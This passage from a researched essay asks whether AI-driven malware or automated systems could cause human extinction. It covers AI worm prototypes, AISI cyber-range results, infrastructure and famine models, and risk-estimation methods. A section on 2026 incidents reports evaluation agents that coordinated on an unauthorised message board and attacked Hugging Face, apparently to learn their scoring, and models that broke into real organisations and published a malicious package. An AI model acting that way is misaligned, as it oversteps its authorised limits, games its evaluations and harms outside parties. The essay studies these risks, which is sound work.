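Infected machines without a GPU extend the worm's reach, but they rely on infected machines with GPUs for their reasoning. Guan and colleagues point out that the worm has no single point of failure, because a copy that loses one GPU host can switch to another. That makes it harder to stop than malware that relies on one company's service. But if defenders removed most of the GPU hosts, many infected devices would have to wait for responses from the few that remained.

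This limit may weaken. In a test by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 while running on a single GPU. The researchers expect it to fit on a high-end gaming card too, though they did not try it. If such small models become good at hacking, home computers with these cards could host them.

### Attacks on harder networks

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks. One called "The Last Ones" imitates a small, weakly defended company. Completing it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. The first version AISI tested succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI reported that the newer version also completed a second range,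 "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that range before.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

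The two Astra models found routes that the designers hadn't intentionally put there, which ordinary worms can't do. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests were also disabled.

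The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that they don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team. Both can be right, because the models might do better with larger budgets or human guidance but worse against defenders who respond to the attack.

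The ranges test break-ins rather than self-copying, and the strongest models would be hard to use in a worm. OpenAI has not published the weights of either Astra model, so malware would have to use them through OpenAI's service unless someone stole the weights. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, attacking a million similar networks would cost $168 million and send about 73 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) through accounts that OpenAI could close. Attackers with stolen access keys could shift the bill to someone else, but OpenAI could still see the traffic.

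The models a worm can carry are weaker, but they are improving too. In its 2025 report, AISI put publicly available models four to eight months behind the best private ones. If that gap holds, anyone might be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra in 2027, though it might need far more than one GPU to run.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of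 them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. According to the Anadolu Agency, one of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

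These incidents are important evidence that capable software can launch an attack without a person wanting one, since neither company had ordered an attack on these outside organisations. They are weaker evidence about how far such an attack could spread. Fifteen systems is far fewer than the 75,000 that Slammer infected, and the companies were running the models themselves, so they could stop the agents once they knew what was happening. An agent running from stolen weights on other people's servers would be harder to stop. It is still worrying that OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents.

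People have used AI in larger attacks. Guan and colleagues describe a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which the company's Claude Code tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and human operators stepped in at four to six points. The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. According to Engadget, the attack in Britain took some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services offline for days. These attacks show that AI can do much of a hacker's job, but none is an example of a self-copying agent.

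### AI on the defending side

Defenders can use the same abilities. A software company can have a model search its code before release, and one repair can protect every customer. The company also has the source code and can test each repair, while an attacker often has to work without the source code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest for automatic defence systems, which ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

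Guan and colleagues suggest turning their prototype into a tool that finds and fixes weaknesses in its owner's network. The tool would have to avoid disrupting networks as Welchia, a 2003 worm, did. Welchia removed another worm and installed Microsoft's patch on the computers it entered, but the traffic it generated disrupted networks.

Once a fix is written, owners still have to install it, which can be slow, as it was with the PHP fixes of October 2026. Hospitals and factories often can't restart equipment at will, and many old devices no longer receive updates. If AI shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and an attack from weeks to hours, owners who patch once a month will be exposed most of the time, even if a fix is available immediately.

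In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh advises organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours, watch for intruders continuously, and be able to isolate infected systems while keeping essential services running. He concedes that none of this advice is new. Much of it would help against an AI worm even if the worm used an attack for which no patch existed. For example, dividing a network into sections reduces the number of machines that an infected machine can reach. A security team would have time to do this while a worm was spreading if the spread took days, but Slammer spread too quickly.

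AI will probably help attackers most against neglected machines and defenders most on networks with skilled staff. The machines that are easiest to infect, such as old routers and cameras, can't run an agent that carries its own model. The servers that can run one are expensive, and their owners have good reason to protect them. The advantage could shift to attackers if small models improve faster than people secure the machines able to run them.

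### Does it still count as a simple machine?

An AI-written worm can still be a narrow system. AI may help the worm's author include more attacks and make fewer mistakes, but the finished worm can't respond to a defence that nobody anticipated.

Guan and colleagues' prototype worm can respond to what it finds. It examines unfamiliar machines, makes plans, drops the ones that fail and passes useful discoveries to its other copies. It runs on a general-purpose model that can also write essays or explain chemistry. The worm therefore gets past the old limits by using some general intelligence, which the capacity argument holds is unnecessary for controlling the means of destruction.

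A defender of the argument could reply that the prototype is still very far from superintelligence, since its model often makes basic errors in code. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks only a superintelligence could be dangerous. But a defender who makes this reply accepts that the danger depends on what the software can work out as well as what it controls, and so can no longer claim that intelligence is irrelevant.

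The claim that artificial intelligence removes the limits on malware does not explain how disruption would lead to extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that AI-generated malware could cripple a country's financial system or infrastructure. It classes this as a catastrophic risk, from which recovery is generally possible.

The abilities that make an AI worm harder to stop also make it more dependent on industry. The Slammer worm needed only a vulnerable computer and a network connection, whereas a worm that carries its own AI model needs powerful servers with electricity, cooling and spare parts.

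## Could a worldwide loss of computers and infrastructure kill everyone?

Malware can kill people only through things computers control or tasks people can no longer do without them. Turchin and Denkenberger list many possible targets and say they left some out to avoid giving terrorists ideas. The table sorts the main targets by strength of evidence. "Shown" means software, hackers or researchers have done it at least once, "plausible" means known methods might do it on a larger scale, and "speculative" means it would require machines or events nobody has yet seen.

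| Target | Shown | Plausible | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Blackouts of a few hours in Ukraine | A national blackout lasting days or weeks | A worldwide blackout lasting years |
| Water and sewage | One large sewage spill in Australia | Several cities without running water | Most of the world without running water |
| Transport | Ports, a fuel pipeline and airlines at a standstill for days | Weeks of disruption in several countries | Hijacked autopilots that crash planes into nuclear plants |
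| Food | Meat plants closed for a day or so | Empty shops across a country | Worldwide famine |
| Vehicles and robots | Remote control of a single car, by researchers | Crashes in thousands of cars of one model | Cars that hunt people, home robots that attack their owners |
| Nuclear plants | A failed monitoring display at an idle American reactor | A meltdown after a long blackout | Meltdowns at most of the world's reactors |
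| Laboratories that make DNA | A falsified DNA order, in a researchers' test | Delivery of dangerous DNA to someone who didn't order it | An automated laboratory that prints a pandemic virus |

In 2000, a former contractor with a grudge sent radio commands to sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, Australia. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (2024) reports that the attack spilled a million litres of sewage into the local water system. This was an insider's attack on one town, and no worm has done anything similar.

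Nuclear plants seem the most frightening target because reactors and spent fuel need cooling for years. Most estimates of eventual deaths from Chernobyl fall between 4,000 and 60,000. If each of the world's 440 or so reactors caused as many deaths, between 2 million and 26 million people would die. Burning fuel stores could raise the death toll, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to threaten the species.

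Turchin and Denkenberger's example for DNA laboratories is a machine, presented by the geneticist Craig Venter, that could "print" a flu virus without human help. Malware that took over such a machine would only start the outbreak, and whether it could kill everyone would depend on the virus.

### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts

Stuxnet showed that software can break machinery. It reprogrammed the controllers that set the speed of Iran's uranium centrifuges, making the centrifuges spin too fast and then too slow while operators saw recordings of normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the time of the attack, and outside analysts think Stuxnet had broken many of them.

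Stuxnet took years to prepare. Its makers, whom journalists have identified as American and Israeli, used four Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't know about. They knew the layout of the Iranian plant and reportedly tested the code on centrifuges of the same type. Stuxnet also infected roughly 100,000 computers elsewhere, but it did no physical damage there because it acted only when it found that plant's arrangement of equipment.

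Hackers first caused a blackout on 23 December 2015, when about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies lost electricity for one to six hours. The hackers had entered the companies' networks at least six months earlier, using infected email attachments, and had studied how each company ran its grid. On the day, they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They then wiped computers, damaged the equipment operators needed to close the breakers remotely, and flooded a call centre with calls. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

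A year later, malware called Industroyer did the switching itself and cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. Researchers at the security company Dragos later concluded that it was also meant to disable protective equipment, so that lines might be damaged when engineers restored the power, but that part of the attack failed.

A worm can infect a million computers by exploiting one flaw, but an attacker has to study each plant to control the machinery those computers run. AI models might do much of this work faster than people can. An attacker could instead erase every computer within reach, leaving operators unable to see what their grid is doing. That would be easier to do on a large scale but probably also easier to repair, since most of the machinery would be intact.

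Some machinery would still break. In 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-tonne diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing its circuit breaker at the wrong moments. Large power transformers would be the worst loss, because they are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*).

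### What large computer failures have done

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update are closer to the "erase everything" attack, because both disabled computers regardless of what those computers ran. The table compares them with WannaCry.

| Event | What stopped | Recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, British health service, May 2017 | At least 80 of 236 NHS trusts in England had disruption, and cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments | About a week | £92 million |
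| NotPetya, June 2017 | The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all its computers, and 17 of its 76 port terminals had serious trouble | Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in 10 days | $250–300 million for Maersk, about $10 billion worldwide |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers, with thousands of cancelled flights and many postponed operations | About 99 per cent of the computers were back within 10 days | $5.4 billion for large American companies, by one insurer's estimate |

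Nobody has confirmed a death from any of these three events, but a patient who dies after a delayed scan or a longer ambulance journey may not be counted. A study of English hospitals found no significant rise in deaths during WannaCry. But after a ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company in June 2024, a hospital trust found that the long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. The economist Hannah Neprash and two colleagues estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 elderly or disabled patients from 2016 to 2021.

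The CrowdStrike failure is the best available test of what happens when millions of machines fail at once. Technicians had to restart many of the computers and delete a faulty file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The damage was far out of proportion to the number of machines affected because they were concentrated in airlines, banks and hospitals.

The repair also went well because the electricity stayed on, the phones worked, and technicians could look up the instructions on another computer, none of which would be true in a worldwide failure. If every computer had failed, the repair might have stalled rather than just taken longer, because the people and suppliers needed for each repair would have been waiting for repairs of their own.

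### From a blackout to a famine

Infrastructure loss means a long and widespread failure of electricity, communications and the industry that depends on them. It could follow a cyberattack, a solar storm, a deadly pandemic that kept workers at home, or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which send out a pulse that destroys electronics.

Short blackouts kill few people. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, millions could not take a train or pay by card, but engineers restored 99 per cent of the grid by the next day (Euronews, 2025). In August 2003 about 50 million North Americans lost power, partly because of a software fault in an alarm system. Researchers estimated that 90 more people than usual died in New York City, which had a population of about 8 million. At that rate, a worldwide blackout of the same length would kill about 90,000 people.

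Deaths would not stay at that rate in a longer blackout, because stocks run out one after another.

| Time | What runs out or stops |
|---|---|
| Hours | Phones, electric trains, card payments, and water in tall buildings |
| Days | Hospital generators, filling stations, refrigerated food, sewage pumping, and water in many towns |
| Weeks | Insulin, dialysis supplies, and the chemicals that make water safe |
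| Months | Stored food |
| About a year | Diesel for tractors, and the last fertiliser and pesticide |
| Years | Spare parts, tools, hybrid seed, and the protection of new generations by vaccines |

Water supplies fail early because pumps need electricity. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites simulations in which power cuts after a hurricane reduced a drinking-water system's resilience by nearly half. Towns with water towers have a reserve, which *Providing Non-food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, by Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, notes would last much longer if people used water only for survival. People who rely on desalination or deep wells would be in the most danger. For deep wells, the same paper suggests removing the pump and lowering a container down the pipe, which would supply some people but not a desert city of millions.

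Hospitals would fail soon afterwards. After a power cut in Berlin, the German hospital federation warned that emergency generators provide only a basic supply, and only for a limited time, according to heise online's *Power outage in Berlin massively burdened the healthcare system*. Most dialysis patients would die within a few weeks, and most people with type 1 diabetes would die soon after their insulin ran out. Infections would probably kill many more people than the loss of advanced treatment would. Abdelkhaliq and colleagues say that without industry, vaccines would be impossible to make and even basic antibiotics would be difficult. They still expect infectious disease to kill fewer people than it did in preindustrial times, because people would know about germs and could make soap from animal fat and wood ash.

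Filling stations would stop within hours or days because their pumps are electric, though plenty of fuel would remain in their tanks. The world's diesel stocks are about a third larger than what farms use in a year, according to figures that Moersdorf's team cites. If people could get the fuel out and only farms used it, tractors could run for about 16 months. Fertiliser would run short much sooner, because only the previous year's surplus would be left, about 12 per cent of what farmers normally spread.

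An attacker might also strike at a time when the damage would be worse. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) warns of attacks on power networks during storms, and notes that hackers hit European oil terminals in early 2022, when demand for gas was at its peak. A blackout in a northern winter would kill people through cold before food shortages became the main problem, and a blackout just before harvest could waste a year's crop.

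The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag judged that after a long, widespread power cut it would be "nearly impossible" to prevent the collapse of society. It considered a single country, which could at least hope for help from abroad. The death toll would depend heavily on how long the power stayed off.

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that links the food supply to the electric grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce. The researchers checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. In the model, a cyberattack on the American grid badly disrupted food supplies, but fair distribution might still prevent famine. An electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could cause widespread famine if the damage took a year to repair. To do as much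 harm, malware would have to keep the grid down for a similar time, either by breaking equipment or by reinfecting computers as fast as people restored them.

### Harvests without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much food the world could grow if the power never came back. They took maps of maize, rice, soya and wheat yields from around 2010, divided into cells about 9 kilometres across, and compared the yields with the use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery in each cell. They also allowed for climate and soil. Their model has the form

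ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where μ is the expected yield, each x is an input or a local condition, and each β measures its effect. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the yield, taking away an input lowers the yield by a percentage rather than a fixed number of tonnes. Going from full irrigation to none, for example, cuts maize yields by 40 per cent if nothing else changes.

The team then changed the inputs to match a world without industry. In the first year, farmers keep their tractors running but lose electric irrigation and about nine-tenths of their fertiliser and pesticide. After that, they have no fuel, pesticide or factory-made fertiliser. Cattle pull the ploughs, and their manure is the only fertiliser.

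| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. North America and Oceania lose almost 48 per cent in the second phase, and parts of Central Europe could lose 75 per cent. Africa loses only about 26 per cent because many of its farmers already use few industrial inputs.

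The real losses would probably be larger, as the team says. The model compares farms with and without tractors, but farmers who work without tractors today have the tools, seed and skills to farm by hand. A farmer whose tractor has just stopped may have none of these. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy each year, and seed saved from that crop yields less. The model also performs poorly where yields are already low, and it predicts that rice yields would rise by over 10 per cent without pesticides, which is hard to believe.

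*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, despite the gloomier assumption that yields fall to preindustrial levels, about 60 per cent below today's. It estimates that the world could still grow 115 per cent of the food it needs if people stopped feeding edible crops to livestock, stopped making biofuel, halved food waste, and planted many more beans and peas, which add nitrogen to the soil.

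That is possible because the world now grows far more than people eat directly. The total is about 3.8 billion tonnes a year by dry weight, and people need about 1.5 billion. But 40 per cent of that total would only just meet the need, leaving hardly any margin for a bad harvest, rats or hoarding. The food would also be in the wrong places.

| Continent | Food per person without industry (calories a day) | Stored food (months) |
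|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 7,400 | 13.2 |
| North America | 5,500 | 9.7 |
| South America | 3,300 | 5.0 |
| Asia | 2,200 | 3.4 |
| Africa | 1,800 | 1.7 |
| Europe | 1,300 | 6.9 |

Africa's yields fall slightly in one study, while the continent has a food shortage in the other. Both results can be right, because African farms have little output to lose and already produce too little to feed the population.

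Cole and colleagues propose moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, mostly to North America. Abdelkhaliq and colleagues worked out how to transport them in shipping containers with holes cut in the sides, on cargo ships pulled by large kites. The journey would take about 33 days, and the ships would carry grain on the way back. At full capacity, the ships could move 500 million people a year, but the plan requires moving only about 60 million a year because it spreads the journeys over seven or eight years.

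Both studies examine what is technically possible and leave aside politics and economics. Abdelkhaliq and colleagues say that meeting nearly everyone's needs depends on global cooperation. Governments without phones seem unlikely to organise the largest migration in history, and North Americans seem unlikely to welcome 400 million hungry people. If nobody moved, the 440 million would go short even if every continent shared its own food perfectly. Sharing food within continents would also be difficult, since most people in large cities would have to walk to it. Billions of deaths seem quite possible.

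### Could people go back to 1995?

Sotos uses the term "systems denial" for the idea that civilisation can no longer function without machines connected to the internet. His examples are the attacks on Maersk and on Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the American East Coast's fuel. He calls the danger debatable because the world managed without such machines in 1995. But he also worries that the systems supplying food, water and energy are online without safeguards like those that protect nuclear weapons, and that hackers could cause breakdowns "of unplumbed depth".

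The 1995 argument is a good answer to the claim that people need the internet to stay alive. Nearly 6 billion people lived without it then, and they were no hardier than people today. The Colonial Pipeline attack also illustrates the point. The hackers attacked the company's office computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, although the pipes and pumps were undamaged.

Turchin and Denkenberger argue the opposite. Power stations, transport and food producers once managed without computers, they write, but as automation continues, turning off the computers will leave people without food, heating and medicine. A country that loses its computers overnight is worse off than one that hasn't yet bought them, because it no longer has many of the things that let people work without them. In 1995 there were paper records, staff who knew how to use them, larger local stocks and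 telephone lines that carried their own power. Companies have since got rid of many of these because they cost money and seemed to serve no purpose. Britain, for example, plans to switch off its old telephone network in January 2027.

The time it would take to rebuild the old methods matters more than whether they still exist. Many could return in weeks or months, since a shop can record sales in a notebook and a retired engineer can teach others to run a substation. But the food in shops would last only days, so large numbers of people could die before the old methods returned, even if society could eventually function well with the technology of 1995.

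The comparison also assumes that the electricity stays on. A world without electricity would look more like the early nineteenth century, when there were about a billion people. If the population fell that far, more than 7 billion people would die. The surviving population would still be about a million times larger than the thousand or so people at which extinction becomes a serious possibility.

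### Who would survive

Turchin and Denkenberger compare civilisation to an animal, in which a very small injury can kill every cell. The comparison works for cities but not for the species, because people, unlike cells, can leave and grow their own food.

Some people have little to lose from a blackout. In 2023 about 670 million people had no electricity at home, and many of them farm with hand tools. Abdelkhaliq and colleagues point out that those who fetch their water from rivers or springs could keep doing so without pumps. They would lose medicines, imported food and aid, and refugees might overwhelm some of them. But leaving fewer than 1,000 of these people alive would mean killing all but one in 670,000, and a lack of electricity can't do that because they already live without it.

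Richer places would recover at different speeds, because an attack would miss some things. Maersk could rebuild its network quickly because a power cut in Ghana happened to keep a server with an essential copy of its records offline during the attack. In the meantime, staff took bookings by phone and on paper, and the company's chairman said business fell by only about 20 per cent. Malware that waits long enough before acting can corrupt backups too, but it can't reach a copy on a disconnected disk.

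Restarting a grid is harder than restoring a computer because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers begin with a few that don't, such as some hydroelectric dams, and use them to start the others. A single region that restarted its grid could make parts for its neighbours. To prevent this recovery, malware would have to stop every such region for years. Engineers could respond by disconnecting the controls and running some equipment by hand, as they did in Ukraine.

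People would also improvise. *Repurposed Ovens for Space Heating Following Global Catastrophic Infrastructure Loss* (Jose, Raxworthy and colleagues, 2025) describes an electric oven converted into a wood-burning stove that gave out 2.6 kilowatts, about as much as a large electric heater. A farmer without machines can grow four hectares of wheat, enough for about 20 people, according to *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017). People could also train many of the world's roughly 1.4 billion cattle to pull ploughs.

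Denkenberger's team studied a much worse case, in which a nuclear war darkens the sky and industry also fails. Most of the factory-made foods suggested for a nuclear winter would be unavailable. The team proposes extracting protein from leaves with hand presses, growing mushrooms on dead trees, fishing, and planting hardy crops from the Tibetan plateau in the tropics. It calculates that this could feed everyone with minimal preparation, but says its figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten. If the true amount of food were a tenth of what people need, most of humanity would starve, but there would still be enough for about 800 million people.

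## How can anyone put a probability on such an event?

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. Nobody can do that for human extinction, which has never happened, or for an autonomous nuclear weapon, which no country seems to have built. Governments still have to decide how much effort to put into preventing both. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, there is no alternative to using rough, contested probabilities based partly on experts' judgement. It compares this kind of decision with the one to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which NASA had to make even though the engineers who warned against the launch had no large trials to draw on.

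Researchers estimate such probabilities by multiplying the chances of each step in a chain of events, drawing fault trees, looking at how often similar events have happened, or asking experts.

### Multiplying along the chain

For any one route to extinction, the four links of the capacity argument give

P(extinction) = P(trigger) × P(reach, given the trigger) × P(lethality, given both) × P(no recovery, given all three)

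One example is an arsenal that launches by accident, without an order from any leader. The values below only illustrate the method, and nobody has measured them.

| Link | What has to happen | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fault fires most of an arsenal at cities at some point in the next 100 years | 1 in 10 |
| Reach | Enough soot rises to ruin harvests in both hemispheres | 1 in 5 |
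| Lethality | Hunger, cold and disease kill all but a few thousand people | 1 in 100 |
| Failure to recover | The last groups die out | 1 in 2 |

These multiply to 1 in 10,000 over the century. If the chance for lethality were 1 in 10 instead, the result would be 1 in 1,000, and if it were 1 in 1,000, the result would be 1 in 100,000. A tenfold change in any other link would change the result just as much, so the least certain link matters most. Here that is lethality, because no famine model comes close to predicting the deaths of all but a few thousand people. Errors also compound, so if the figures for trigger, reach and lethality were each three times too low, the result would be 27 times too low.

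The word "given" in the formula matters because the chance of each link depends on whether the earlier ones hold. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that smoke from burning cities does far more harm than most scientists think. If it does, reach, lethality and failure to recover each have a 1 in 2 chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 1 in 100 chance. Averaged over both possibilities, each has a 5.9 per cent chance. Multiplying those three averages by the 1 in 10 chance of a trigger gives about 1 in 49,000. The correct answer is about 1 in 800, because if one of these links holds, the others are much more likely to hold too.

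The trigger may also affect the later links. A government is most likely to switch on an automatic system during a crisis, when more of its weapons are ready to fire, so an accident then would be larger than in an ordinary week.

Two people whose answers differ a hundredfold can use this method to find the step they disagree about. But it doesn't provide the probabilities for the steps, and it covers only one route at a time. Dividing the story into enough steps can also make almost any outcome look unlikely. Ten steps that each have an 80 per cent chance, given the steps before, have only an 11 per cent chance of all happening, and anyone who guesses slightly low at every step will end up with a final estimate that is much too low.

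### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories invented fault trees in the early 1960s to check the launch controls of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that an event tree works forwards from a first failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it holds or fails. The chain above is a single branch of an event tree.

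A fault tree links failures with logic gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the failures below it happen, and the event above an OR gate happens if at least one does. If two independent failures each have a 10 per cent chance, the event above them has a 1 per cent chance with an AND gate and a 19 per cent chance with an OR gate.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree in which six conditions must all hold:

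- a self-improving AI can become superintelligent;
- somebody builds one;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it.

Barrett and Baum could not tell which kind of gate to use at two points in their tree, so they labelled these gates "AND/OR?". For example, nobody knows whether safety measures built in beforehand would be enough by themselves, or would work only alongside measures taken while the AI was improving itself. If each set of measures had a 10 per cent chance of failing, the combined chance of failure would be 1 per cent with an AND gate and 19 per cent with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum left assigning probabilities to later work.

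Much of this tree wouldn't apply to a simple machine such as a tripwire, which doesn't improve itself, has no goals to make safe and can't be deterred. The tree is also built on the assumption that a superintelligence that escaped control could cause a catastrophe. Whether a tripwire could cause one is the main point in dispute, so its tree would need new branches for reach, lethality and humanity's failure to recover.

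An earlier fault tree, in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), does include numbers. They estimated how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles in response to a false alarm. To do this, they combined the rate of false alarms with the chance that officers would pass one up to the country's leader and the chance that the leader would then fire. American records for 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year, and either none or two serious ones. They took one in 50 years as the most likely rate of crises, counting only the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

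Because most of these inputs were uncertain, the researchers gave each one a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random. The average result was a 2 per cent chance of war each year, and the median was 0.9 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1 per cent. A constant 2 per cent a year would make such a war more likely than not within 35 years.

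The chance that a leader would launch in response to an alarm was one of the hardest inputs to estimate, because no leader ever has. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm that had led a leader to explicitly consider launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. For events that have never happened, their method starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for what has happened so far. After one alarm without a launch, this gives an average chance of one in three that the next such alarm would lead to a launch, and most of that figure comes from the starting assumption.

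The tree is more useful for comparing safety measures, because many of its errors affect both sides of the comparison. For instance, if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall by about two-thirds.

But the tree ends at the launch, so it covers only the trigger. It also leaves out accidental launches, the case closest to the capacity argument. Estimating their probability would require details of launch equipment that governments keep secret, and even governments may not have a good estimate. A separate RAND report on inadvertent nuclear war concluded that the United States did not appear to have a method it used consistently to assess the risk. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, most risk assessments in nuclear arms control rely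 on intuition and experience, and their results vary widely.

### What a clean record proves

No country has attacked another with nuclear weapons since August 1945. If the chance of an attack had been the same every year, a rule of thumb is that 3 divided by the number of years without one gives an upper limit on that chance, with about 95 per cent confidence. For 81 years the limit is just under 4 per cent a year. Barrett and colleagues made a similar calculation for 37 years of modern warning systems and got 8 per cent.

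These limits are high. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, there would still be a 44 per cent chance of 81 quiet years in a row. The record is therefore consistent with a risk of 1 per cent a year, and it fits a risk of one in a million a year even better.

The answer also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as similar. Counting false alarms instead of years gives a much weaker result. Nobody launched after the four serious alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, but four cases rule out only a launch probability above 53 per cent per alarm. In all four, people were there to question the warnings. There are no past cases for an arsenal that fires itself. Malware has a longer record, with decades of worms and no mass deaths, but nearly all of those worms could use only the attacks built into them.

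Extinction raises a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to record it. If 1,000 planets each had a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction every year and another 1,000 each had a 5 per cent risk, about 922 of the safer planets and 16 of the more dangerous ones would still have people on them after 81 years. The people on all 938 would look back on a history without an extinction, including those on the 16 planets where the risk was high.

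Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some say the clean record carries no information about the risk, since any survivor would see one. Others reply that 98 per cent of surviving planets are the safer kind, so survivors should still think theirs is probably one of them. The dispute matters less for smaller disasters. An accidental nuclear war or a worm that wrecked every power grid would probably have left many survivors, so the fact that neither has happened is evidence about the risk, though it covers only a few decades.

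### Asking experts

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people attending a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. As Sotos reports, the respondents put the chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5 per cent. Their median estimate for extinction through nuclear war was 1 per cent. The survey was small and informal, and people who attend such a conference probably worry about global catastrophes more than most.

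A much more careful attempt ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament for experts on these risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other, with prize money for those who did well. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

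| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The nuclear figures come from reader comments beneath the announcement that quote the full report, and the experts' figure for AI comes from the Longterm Wiki's page *Forecasting Research Institute*. The Forecasting Research Institute says the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was almost as large for nuclear extinction as for AI.

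Neither row is an estimate for the capacity argument, because the AI question includes superintelligence and the nuclear question includes wars that people start deliberately. An estimate for extinction caused by a self-firing arsenal should be lower than the figure for all nuclear wars, since a self-firing arsenal is only one way such a war could start.

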